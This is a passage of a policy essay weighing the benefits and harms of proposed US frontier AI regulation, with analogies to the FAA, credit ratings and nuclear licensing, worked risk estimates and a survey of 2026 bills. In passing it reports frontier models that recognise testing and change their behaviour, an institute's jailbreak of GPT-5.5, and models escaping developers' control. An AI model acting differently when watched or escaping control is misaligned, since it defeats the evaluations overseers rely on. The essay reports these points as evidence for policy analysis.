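Boeing's employees checked the plane against standards that the FAA had developed over decades. An AI regulator would be more dependent on the companies it oversees, because the standards would also come largely from the developers. But it would have only a few dozen releases to examine each year, so it could do much more of the checking itself.

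Early AI laws have followed the industry's preferences fairly closely. CSIS found that the state bills that passed mirrored what companies already did, while the strictest ones failed. The three leading developers have each published a blueprint for a federal law, and Khan notes that OpenAI's came out the same week Altman met congressional leaders. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, since legislators may copy industry practice because nobody has tried anything else, and a company can propose a good rule. A better test is whether the rule would make the company do anything it wasn't already planning.

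A bill invites regulatory capture if it holds a developer only to the developer's own plan and no official can reject that plan. Congress can reduce this danger by giving the agency its own testers, requiring it to disclose its meetings with companies, and protecting whistleblowers. Simple rules also help, though they can be crude. Kokotajlo likes the idea of a pause partly because a company would find it harder to bend than a more nuanced policy.

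Defenders of regulation can fairly ask whether a captured agency is worse than no agency. Without one, each company decides what is safe and can weaken its own promises, as ARI says the leading developers have done.

### Fewer and larger developers

Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for a large company and a small one. Suppose a licence costs $30 million in tests, lawyers and secure computers. That is less than 1% of the $4 billion Calder spends each year, but half of the $60 million Dunmore spends. Even if Dunmore's models were safe, it might close or sell itself to Calder.

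Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes this argument about privacy law, and cites a 2022 study that found 33% fewer new apps entering the European market. The study is good evidence that rules can deter small firms, but it doesn't easily apply to frontier AI. Two people with a laptop can make an app. A company that can't afford $30 million for a licence can't afford a $1 billion training run either, so the price of computing power already keeps most newcomers out.

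The danger is greater if the rule also covers models less advanced than the frontier. In one of the 2023 stories, Congress bans unlicensed models above a fixed amount of computing power. Every useful open-weight model becomes illegal, and customers have to buy from a few large companies, which end up running the economy. Before the ban, people in the story studied and modified open-weight models because they could inspect them. A law that stopped this work would mean less independent safety research.

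Defenders may welcome having fewer developers, because a race among three is easier to slow than a race among thirty, and a small agency can watch three companies closely. The story's characters find this funny, since it would give those three companies enormous power. Both sides have a point, so a sensible bill would avoid creating this trade-off unnecessarily. A computing threshold that nobody can raise is a bad sign, because it covers more ordinary companies as chips get cheaper. A fee that ignores company size is also a bad sign. The government could run the tests on small developers' models for free and exempt research that never produces a powerful model.

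### False assurance

When a model passes an official test, people relax. Customers connect it to more of their systems, insurers charge less, and worried legislators move on to other issues. If the test was weak, the model is as dangerous as before and people are less prepared for the danger.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate each slice. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three biggest agencies' yearly revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because they were rating complicated securities. After the loans went bad, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices in 2007 and 2008, nearly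 a third of which had carried its top rating, AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009).

Regulation was part of the problem because, for decades, federal rules had used credit ratings to decide what some financial firms could buy and how much money they had to hold in reserve. An opinion that the seller had paid for therefore worked as a kind of official permission. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that Senate investigators called the inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis". Congress's main reform law nevertheless did little about who pays the agencies, and Insurance Journal (2011) describes the conflict of interest as surviving the law.

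Illinois may be about to repeat this arrangement with its frontier AI law, under which the developer pays the auditor. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, because the law has only vague requirements for who may audit and how.

Rating agencies could check their ratings against decades of defaults, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a safety test against. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a test gives developers a target to aim at. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that developers will avoid costly reviews altogether by passing off new models as slightly improved old ones. Boeing similarly benefited from presenting the MAX as a version of a plane that first flew in 1967.

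The most worrying clause in a bill would give a developer immunity from lawsuits for passing a test. A safer bill would have the agency assign the auditor, require each certificate to list the dangers nobody tested for, and cancel the certificate after a major update. The Senate investigators wanted regulators to rank rating agencies by accuracy, and an AI agency could do something similar for auditors by planting known weaknesses in a model and publishing how many each auditor missed.

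Even a mediocre test can reveal a weakness that the developer can then fix. The harm comes from what people do after a system passes, so a bill can keep the test but give less weight to a passing result.

### Safety work that becomes paperwork

In the first of the 2023 stories, an engineer called Alice fears that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. But the model is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos, and the agency won't approve it until someone fixes that. Her manager orders her to work on the recognition problem. Everyone involved knows the rules are out of date, because Congress passed them before a major technical advance.

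Tabarrok's example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It doesn't require them to choose the less harmful option. The White House office in charge found that full reviews completed from 2010 to 2018 took four and a half years on average, and the final documents often ran to hundreds of pages. Tabarrok complains that oil and gas projects have exemptions while solar and wind farms don't, so a law that was a great victory for environmentalists now slows the move to clean energy. He overstates the contrast, because the Energy Department widened an exemption for some solar projects in the same month that he published the post. But Congress did exempt some oil and gas drilling in 2005, and a large oil company can afford a long review more easily than a small clean-energy firm.

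Environmental reviews are slow partly because opponents can sue over anything the study left out. Most AI proposals give outsiders no such right. An AI law may also be meant to delay dangerous models, whereas delaying a wind farm defeats the purpose of an environmental law. The comparison holds best for the demands on experts' time. If Calder has forty people who can find new kinds of danger and a law keeps thirty of them filling in forms, only ten are left to look for dangers the law's drafters didn't foresee.

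So far there is more evidence of developers doing too little paperwork than too much. Bullock describes the safety framework xAI published under California's law as cursory and general, although it covers the required items. The obvious remedy is to demand longer documents, but that could cause the different failure seen in Alice's case.

A statute that lists specific tests is a warning sign, because only Congress could change the list. The agency should be able to drop a test that no longer reveals problems, and it could require each developer to reserve part of its testing time for dangers chosen by the developer's safety staff. Defenders of regulation can also point out that Alice's manager was under pressure to release the model with or without it. If the company had no legal duties, the manager could have told her to stop testing, or never have hired her.

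### Political use of the power to approve

A government that can approve models can also punish a company by withholding approval. In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told aides that the paper's owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with links to Nixon, soon tried to take over the licences of its two Florida stations. The company kept them, but only after a long and expensive defence. An AI developer would be easier to hurt this way, because a model may be out of date in eight months, whereas a television licence was worth having for decades. Officials could do serious damage just by delaying approval.

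Favouritism can happen without a vindictive president. In another of the 2023 stories, a small group asks to use chips for a harmless study of how models work. The agency refuses without explanation, while approving requests from Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The officials do this without being corrupt, because they find it easier to approve companies whose applications fit the form and whose people they already know.

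A bill gives officials the most freedom to play favourites if it lets them refuse approval "in the national interest" or exempt any company they like. A better bill would tie the decision to published criteria and test results, require written reasons, set a deadline, and let a court review a refusal within days. It could also require the agency to log any contact from the White House about a particular company.

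Supporters of regulation can best reply that the government already has this power in a worse form. When it blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used an export law written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Bullock argues that if Congress does nothing, officials will keep handling serious risks in a "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case" way. A statute with the safeguards above would give a vindictive president less room for misuse than the existing arrangement does, but one that merely authorised what happened in June would make misuse easier, because companies would lose their best legal argument.

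### A weak federal law that cancels stronger state laws

Preemption can make a law worse than no new law, even if the law is full of good ideas. Bullock thinks this is true of the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026. He calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet introduced, but would rather Congress passed nothing than passed it as written.

The problem lies in the draft's wording, which would cancel for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody knows exactly what it covers. Bullock expects judges to consider a state law's practical effect, regardless of what it appears to regulate. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively imposed a rule on slaughterhouses that federal law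 barred states from imposing. By the same reasoning, a state law requiring companies to protect children from harmful chatbots might be struck down if companies could comply only by training the chatbots differently.

The bigger loss would be the laws that states could no longer pass. If models became much more dangerous in 2028, states couldn't regulate their development and would have to wait for Congress, which seldom passes AI laws.

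A weak law could also reduce support for a stronger one, even if it preempts nothing. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls this "regulation fatigue" but finds the evidence for it inconclusive. Some weak rules led to stronger ones and others didn't. The paper concludes that weak rules are worth having and that strong ones would be much better.

Supporters of preemption think the states are the problem. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* warns of a "regulatory cacophony" that would discourage investment across the country. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal framework has to be a single preemptive statute, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Bullock partly agrees. He thinks Illinois, even at its best, has only a small fraction of the federal government's ability to run a complicated programme for companies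 in other states.

That is a reason to want a federal law, but not a reason to cancel state laws on subjects the federal law doesn't cover. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replacing state rules on the same subjects. Readers can check whether a bill does this by comparing the duties it creates with the state duties it would cancel.

### Development that moves out of reach

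A strict rule can push people towards a more harmful alternative. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. One company later reported spending about $500 million to prepare an application of roughly 12,000 pages for a small reactor design. Meanwhile, power companies went on burning coal, which has killed hundreds of times more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. Weak growth in demand, high interest rates and badly managed projects also stopped reactors from being built. But Congress had made the commission responsible for nuclear accidents and not for deaths from coal, so it had little reason to weigh one against the other. An AI regulator that answered only for harm from the models it approved would likewise have little reason to consider harm from whatever people used instead.

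Coal's harm was steady and measurable, and a nuclear accident, though terrible, would have been limited. Nobody can say either about a much more capable AI model, so the case for caution is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power, provided that people don't switch to an equally dangerous model that the regulator can't control.

In one of the 2023 stories, the United States effectively bans advanced AI after a frightening film. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and China continues its work. Within one to four years, the world is back where it was before the ban, except that the work is now spread across countries that care less about safety.

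A mass departure is unlikely under a milder law. Companies can't move data centres worth billions of dollars as they can engineers, and a law that covers every model sold in the United States still applies to a company that has left. The more plausible risks are that a foreign rival catches up, or that customers download an open-weight model because the approved ones are late.

Estimates of how long a customer would have to wait for a comparable open-weight model depend on what is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap over the year, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking. *How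 far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis, separates public tests from private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

| What the measure compares | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability on 3 December 2026, best model overall (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability on 3 December 2026, best American model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka |
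| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The private tests are probably the fairest measure of general ability, and the hacking figure matters most for cyberattacks. All these measures leave out the stronger models that developers keep in-house, so the true gap is wider.

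A recent case suggests that such a gap can give defenders a head start, even if it doesn't stop a dangerous ability from spreading. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Chinese open-weight model that could do the same five months later. In between, according to Anthropic, trusted defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

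A regulator in Washington can inspect Calder's offices, stop American companies from selling or hosting a model, and limit exports of the chips that foreign rivals need. It can also study foreign models once they are public. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the American and British institutes, in July 2026, of another Chinese model's hacking abilities. But neither institute could order the model's developer to delay its release, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have stopped American companies from publishing models, but a criminal could still have downloaded one from a foreign server.

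Defenders of national rules can reply that the gap isn't fixed. Foreign developers improve their models partly by training on the answers of American ones, so holding back Calder 4 might also hold back its imitators. Some dangers also arise entirely within the regulator's reach. A domestic inspector can act on the risk that Calder 4 escapes from Calder's own computers, or that a spy copies it there, whatever happens in China. The limited reach of national rules matters most for misuse, because a criminal can choose the least protected model in the world.

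A bill may delay the release of models without putting the extra time to use. If a model is held back for three months because of its hacking abilities, software companies should get early access to it so they can fix security flaws in their products. A bill whose requirements apply only once a model is released can also push companies to develop models in secret.

### Would an international body close the gap?

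If national regulators can't regulate developers in other countries, an international regulator might. Kokotajlo's most ambitious suggestion in the 2024 discussion was to allow research on human-level AI in only one place, a United Nations project where member countries could watch the work and vote on each major training run. That would make cheating easy to define, because any large training run elsewhere would break the rules. It would also concentrate the most powerful technology in the world in a single project, which is what Ngo and others feared.

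*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting AI development continue in many places, subject to inspection. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which those inspections support. Under the proposal, each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would check the national regulators. Countries that failed the check couldn't import advanced chips.

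Inspection would start with a register that gives every advanced chip its own number and records who owns it. Data centres would report how heavily they use their chips. To check the reports, an auditor could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is being used for an undeclared training run, which the auditor can detect without seeing what the chip is computing. Inspectors would then visit to check that the chips are at their registered locations and that nobody has tampered with them.

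Belfield argues that this could be easier than nuclear inspection in one respect. Each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. This partly answers Koonin, who thinks inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for.

The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips in one place. Belfield admits that it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the number needed or developers learned to spread training over many small sites. The threat to withhold chips would also mean little to a country that made its own. And governments would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that may also be used for military work. Nuclear inspectors faced this difficulty in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while they regularly visited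 its declared sites. The world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Even a perfect inspectorate couldn't delete a model that people had already downloaded, but it could slow the development of the next one. Only an international body would probably be enough for that, and Belfield expects one to take years or decades to build. Its inspectors would also need national records to check. The United States could start requiring notice of large training runs and keeping a register of chips without waiting for a treaty.

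## Estimating whether the net effect is good

A rule on frontier AI can prevent some catastrophes and contribute to others, so deciding whether to support it requires comparing the sizes of its good and bad effects. Nobody can do this precisely, but a rough estimate shows which assumptions the case for the rule depends on.

### What would happen anyway

The estimate starts from the baseline, which is the risk that would remain without the proposal. In December 2026, the baseline already reflects the state and European laws, the threat of lawsuits, the companies' own precautions, and the federal government's informal pressure on releases.

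An advocate who ignores existing protections will overrate the proposal. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 3% a year with no oversight, and existing measures cut it to 2%. A rule that prevents a sixth of the remaining risk removes a third of a percentage point. Calculating from 3% would overstate the reduction as half a point. The benefit of any state protections that the bill cancels must also be subtracted.

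Informal pressure is the hardest part of the baseline to forecast. The president withdrew a draft executive order because, Koonin recounts, he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. He issued a scaled-back version in June 2026, and ten days later his administration blocked Anthropic's models. It therefore makes sense to estimate the net effect twice, once assuming officials keep intervening and once assuming they stop.

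### How American agencies weigh a rule

Federal agencies have a standard method for this kind of comparison, called regulatory impact analysis. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the method in Circular A-4. An agency using it describes the problem, lists several possible responses, predicts what would happen without any of them (the baseline), and estimates the benefits and costs of each response, in dollars where it can. It gives less weight to effects further in the future.

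The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration issued a new one in November 2023, and OMB began applying it to proposed rules in March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump's January 2025 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, required OMB to restore the 2003 version, and OMB did so in February. Some economists regret the reversal. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports updating the circular, with caveats.

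Which version of the circular an agency uses matters less for AI than for climate change, because most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it in less than thirty years, and the discount rate makes less difference to losses that come sooner. The 2003 version has agencies discount future effects at 3% and at 7% a year, while the 2023 version mostly used 2%. A $10 trillion loss thirty years from now counts as $1.3 trillion at 7% and $5.5 trillion at 2%. If the loss is three years away, the figures are $8.2 trillion and $9.4 trillion.

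Circular A-4 binds only agencies, so Congress can pass a bill without the analysis it requires, but a new AI regulator would have to follow the circular when it wrote its rules. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires even independent agencies to submit their rules for White House review. President Trump's January order also tells agencies to find ten old rules to repeal for each new one. A new agency has no old rules, so it would have to argue that its work falls under the order's exemption for national security.

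When an agency can't estimate a rule's benefits, the circular recommends break-even analysis. The agency works out how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs, then considers whether benefits that large are plausible. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, because nobody knows how many attacks a rule will prevent.

Both methods work best for harms that have already happened many times. A car-safety agency can count crashes before and after it changes a brake standard. For rules that would affect the economy by more than $1 billion, OMB also expects a formal analysis of the probabilities, which is reasonable for brakes but very difficult for a disaster that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that even cyber insurers, who face fast-changing threats, correct their models mainly against past claims. It proposes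 imagining possible AI disasters in detail and then having people estimate their odds and costs as an insurance underwriter would. It also cites research suggesting that regulators may get less private information from companies as more companies enter the field, so waiting might not produce better estimates.

European officials apply a looser standard. Under EU law a measure must be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for its aim, is necessary, and does not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. Officials don't have to convert everything into money, but they still have to judge how large the benefit is. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) warns that nobody has a method for deciding when requiring a test of an AI model is proportionate, which leaves much of the decision to each regulator's values.

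### Multiplying the steps

A more useful estimate for AI follows a rule from the danger to the response. A regulator prevents a catastrophe only if the rule covers the developer that would cause it, someone notices the danger, the regulator acts before it's too late, and the action works. So:

**Risk removed = baseline risk × share of developers covered × chance of detection × chance of acting in time × effectiveness of the action**

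Subtracting the induced risk gives the net effect. The share of developers covered should be weighted by the risk each one creates. A rule that covers Calder but misses Dunmore, the small company whose model can help make a virus, may cover most of the industry's spending but much less of its biological risk.

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2% and the rule covers 80% of it. The regulator notices half of the dangers the rule covers, acts in time on 60% of those, and succeeds in 70% of the cases where it does. The rule also creates 0.1 percentage points of new risk, for example because customers trust a weak test. The second column below shows what happens if the regulator is half as likely to notice a danger and half as likely to act in time.

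| | Competent office | Weak office |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk a year | 2% | 2% |
| Share of developers covered | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of detection | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance of acting in time | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Effectiveness of the action | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Risk removed** | **0.336 points** | **0.084 points** |
| Induced risk | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| **Net effect** | **0.236 points less risk** | **0.016 points more risk** |

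The competent office looks fairly good at every step but removes only about a sixth of the risk, because the losses compound from one step to the next. The weak office, applying the same statute, leaves people slightly worse off than no rule would. That estimate is probably still too favourable, since a poor test would tend to create more false assurance than a good one.

Evidence about these factors is thin. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that worked on every harmful request it tried. The tests therefore succeeded at detection. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so no outsider knows how effective the response was.

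Detection may also get harder as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six kinds of AI oversight, from courts' use of sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary promises. Outsiders could understand the sentencing software if its maker had to disclose it. But some frontier models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this. Rost rated all six cases alone, and notes that oversight of the most capable systems might look weak partly because the developers designed it to be weak.

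### Is it worth the money?

A rule that lowers the risk can still cost too much. Suppose this one costs $10 billion a year, mostly through delayed products, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points on net, because $10 billion is a thousandth of $10 trillion. With the competent office, the rule lowers the risk by 0.236 points, which is worth $23.6 billion a year. With the weak office, it still costs $10 billion a year and adds $1.6 billion a year in expected damage.

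The rule has to remove 0.2 points of risk to offset both the risk it induces and its cost. With the coverage and effectiveness in the table, the office's chances of detecting a danger and of acting in time would each have to be about 42%. A senator can ask a prospective director whether the office would detect two dangers in five, and why the director thinks so, without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe.

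### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All these inputs are guesses, and people's guesses about the baseline risk differ enormously. With the competent office's figures, the rule removes 0.017 percentage points of risk if the yearly baseline is 0.1%, and 1.68 points if it is 10%. Below about 0.6%, the rule adds more risk than it removes, so a person who thinks the danger is that small should oppose it even if it's free. Two people can therefore agree about what the regulator would do and still disagree about whether to have one. In practice, some of the risk the rule adds would shrink along with the baseline, since trusting a weak test does little harm if the models are safe.

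In the Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Scott Wallsten argues that we still lack the concepts for judging AI governance, as well as the numbers, and that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings. He proposes an independent institute with about fourteen scholars and $12 million a year. The scholars would study, among other things, whether companies' safety frameworks change what the companies do, which would help estimate the effectiveness factor.

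The factors also aren't independent. Suppose half of the risk comes from dangers that become obvious once millions of people use a model. The regulator notices 90% of these but acts in time on only 30% of those it notices. The other half comes from dangers that show only faint early signs inside a developer's offices. The regulator notices only 10% of these but acts in time on 90% of those it notices. The average chances are still 50% and 60%, as in the table, but the rule now removes 0.202 points instead of 0.336, so it barely does more good than harm. Dependence can also raise the total, if the dangers that are easiest to notice also leave the most time to act. It's safer to calculate the reduction for each kind of danger separately and add the results than to multiply averages.

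A change of government can also lower several factors at once. A president who dislikes the regulator might cut its staff, leave warnings unanswered and settle its court cases. The weak office is therefore a realistic possibility.

The cost test stops working when the stakes get very large. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so eight billion lives come to about $100 quadrillion, and a rule costing $10 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in ten million. Nobody could tell whether a rule had an effect that small, so almost any rule would pass, including two that contradict each other. Even if the loss at stake were only $10 trillion, Wallsten's institute would pay for itself by lowering the risk by about one in 800,000. The institute may well be worth having, but the calculation gives the same result for a useless one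 with the same budget.

Even when the stakes are large, judging a rule still requires comparing the risk it removes with the risk it creates. If a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth billions of dollars, a tiny increase does billions of dollars' worth of harm.

### Checks that need fewer numbers

A proposal that looks good under several sets of assumptions is a better choice than one that looks excellent under only one. The easiest assumption to vary is that the regulator is good at its job. Whistleblower protection does some good even if the agency is mediocre, because an engineer the agency ignores can at least keep working at Calder and warn colleagues. Licensing depends much more on competence, because it can do harm if the office is slow or careless.

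Supporters of a bill tend to picture an agency run by someone who shares their worries, so it also helps to imagine one run by an opponent. The job may go to an official who thinks the danger is imaginary and never uses the powers, or to one who uses them against companies the president dislikes. A duty to publish safety plans would still work fairly well under the first official, since journalists could read the plans, and would give the second little to abuse. A power to block releases "in the national interest" would go unused under the first, and the second could use it to punish disfavored companies.

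The risk might also turn out to be small. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a scare from 2010, when scientists announced a life form with synthetic DNA and people feared that hobbyists would soon make biological weapons. Congress held a hearing, and some people wanted to restrict access to the science. The feared disasters didn't happen, and a later study found that most of the hobbyists were still learning the basics. A harmless decade can be luck, so this doesn't prove the danger was never real, but it is a good reason to consider how much harm a law would do if the fear behind it proved wrong. A small reporting law would waste a little money, while strict licensing might slow useful medicines and software for years.

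Gradual plans work least well if AI progresses twice as fast as expected. Dario Amodei has argued that transparency laws are the right first step against loss of control, because they would give legislators the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which makes the plan look "dangerously naive". Passing one law, collecting reports and then passing another could easily take longer than that. If-then rules do better when progress is fast, because the first law already includes the stricter requirements.

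The net effect depends partly on whether the government can reverse its decision. An expiry date makes a statute easier to drop, but it doesn't undo all of the statute's effects. Small developers that closed because of a licence fee won't reopen when the fee ends, and a state that lost its AI experts under a federal law can't quickly replace them. Waiting can also be irreversible, if Dunmore publishes its model's weights while Congress is still debating.

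The last check is whether a proposal would help people make better decisions later. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 4%. At 4%, the competent office's licensing scheme is well worth its cost. At 0.2%, it adds more risk than it removes, doing $6.6 billion of expected harm a year on top of its $10 billion cost. Learning that the risk is 0.2% in time to avoid the scheme would save $16.6 billion a year. There is a 50% chance that the risk is that low, so the knowledge is worth about $8 billion a year on average. Incident reports and inspections wouldn't settle the question completely, but they would be worth their cost even if they revealed only a small part of the answer.

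### Three published sets of criteria

Others have published their own methods for judging AI policy. One of the most detailed, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), assesses a country's whole collection of AI laws, strategies and official guidance. It uses 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, protection of people's rights, and social and economic effects. The evaluator breaks each criterion into smaller parts, scores each part from 1 (the policy is absent) to 5 (it is fully specified), and must cite the provision behind each score. If the evaluator can't find out whether a provision exists, the part gets no score instead of a 1.

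By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total. Testing and auditing is one of five criteria in the safety category, so it makes up only 4% of the total. A country with no rules on testing but excellent rules on everything else could still score 4.84 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues guard against this by reporting each category separately, and they let evaluators use different weights if they declare them before scoring. They also say that the scores describe what a policy provides on paper, not whether it works, so a country could get full marks for naming a well-funded regulator even if that regulator's tests miss half of the dangers.

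Many policymakers have started using commercial language models to score AI legislation, and the models' value judgements can be hard to see. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) proposes an AI tool with explicit criteria, so that people can argue about the values behind a score. This is an improvement, but a legislator should still be wary of letting a developer's model grade a bill about that developer.

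Guha and colleagues judge a policy by whether it can work more than by how complete it is. They ask whether complying with a rule would reduce the harm it is meant to address at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone can comply. A rule fails the second test if it depends on technology that doesn't exist, or on an agency without the necessary staff. They also look for conflicts between a rule's aims, since pursuing safety, privacy and fairness in one law may mean sacrificing one of them.

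Guha and colleagues' main example of a mismatch is biological weapons. A 2023 study reported that students with no scientific training got advice on causing a pandemic from an hour of using chatbots, but they found that Wikipedia gave much the same advice. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may no longer hold. The comparison is still the right one to make, because it keeps the formula's baseline from including risk that has little to do with AI. Guha and colleagues also suggest that if models become easy to get while laboratories and suppliers of raw materials remain few, controlling the laboratories and suppliers may work better than controlling the models.

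In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, centred on making society more resilient. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it can keep treating patients during a cyberattack, whichever model the attacker used.

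*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Narayanan, who co-wrote it, has summed up the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and thinks proper governance is urgently needed.

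The sum above leaves out resilience because it counts only changes in the chance of a catastrophe, while resilience mostly reduces the damage. If better defences cut the loss from $10 trillion to $8 trillion and the yearly risk stayed at 2%, they would save $40 billion a year on average, more than the competent office would. There is a lot to protect, since American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). But a hospital's back-up plan wouldn't help much against a system that had permanently escaped human control.

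The three approaches would probably disagree about version A, the $300-million-a-year office whose approval the biggest developers would need for every new model. The table compares it with two other proposals. The ratings are inferred from each group's criteria, because none of the groups has judged these proposals.

| Proposal | Prabhakar and colleagues | Guha and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
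|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A:** approval before use | High, because it names a body, a budget, a penalty and an appeal | Low, because nobody agrees on what makes a model safe enough | Low, because people will get similar models elsewhere |
| **Fixed security rules** for storing model weights | Medium, because they are clear and enforceable but narrow | High, because they match the harm and engineers know how to comply | Medium at best, because they only delay the spread of a capability |
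| **Public money** to fix software in hospitals and power grids | Medium, because it improves resilience but adds few duties or rights | High, because it reduces the harm without needing a test for AI | High, because it works whichever model an attacker uses |

The low ratings for version A have different causes, so different evidence would change them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarises the work by Guha's group, says a licensing scheme would need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which could take years to set up, and might burden smaller organisations most. If CAISI developed tests that reliably predicted which models would cause trouble, and small developers could afford to take them, that would answer most of the objection.

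Kapoor and colleagues doubt that a licence can keep a capability scarce, and better tests would do little to persuade them otherwise. They would have more reason to reconsider if open-weight models fell several years behind the frontier instead of several months, or if the main danger turned out to come from models that developers use only in-house.

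## The American bills of 2026 put to the test

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, all before Congress, would each set up a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and another bill would ban superintelligence. None of these had become law by 5 December 2026. Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

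### Where each one stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan has since released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

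Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three current versions with support from both parties. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Politico* published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, after the company had shown it to lawmakers.

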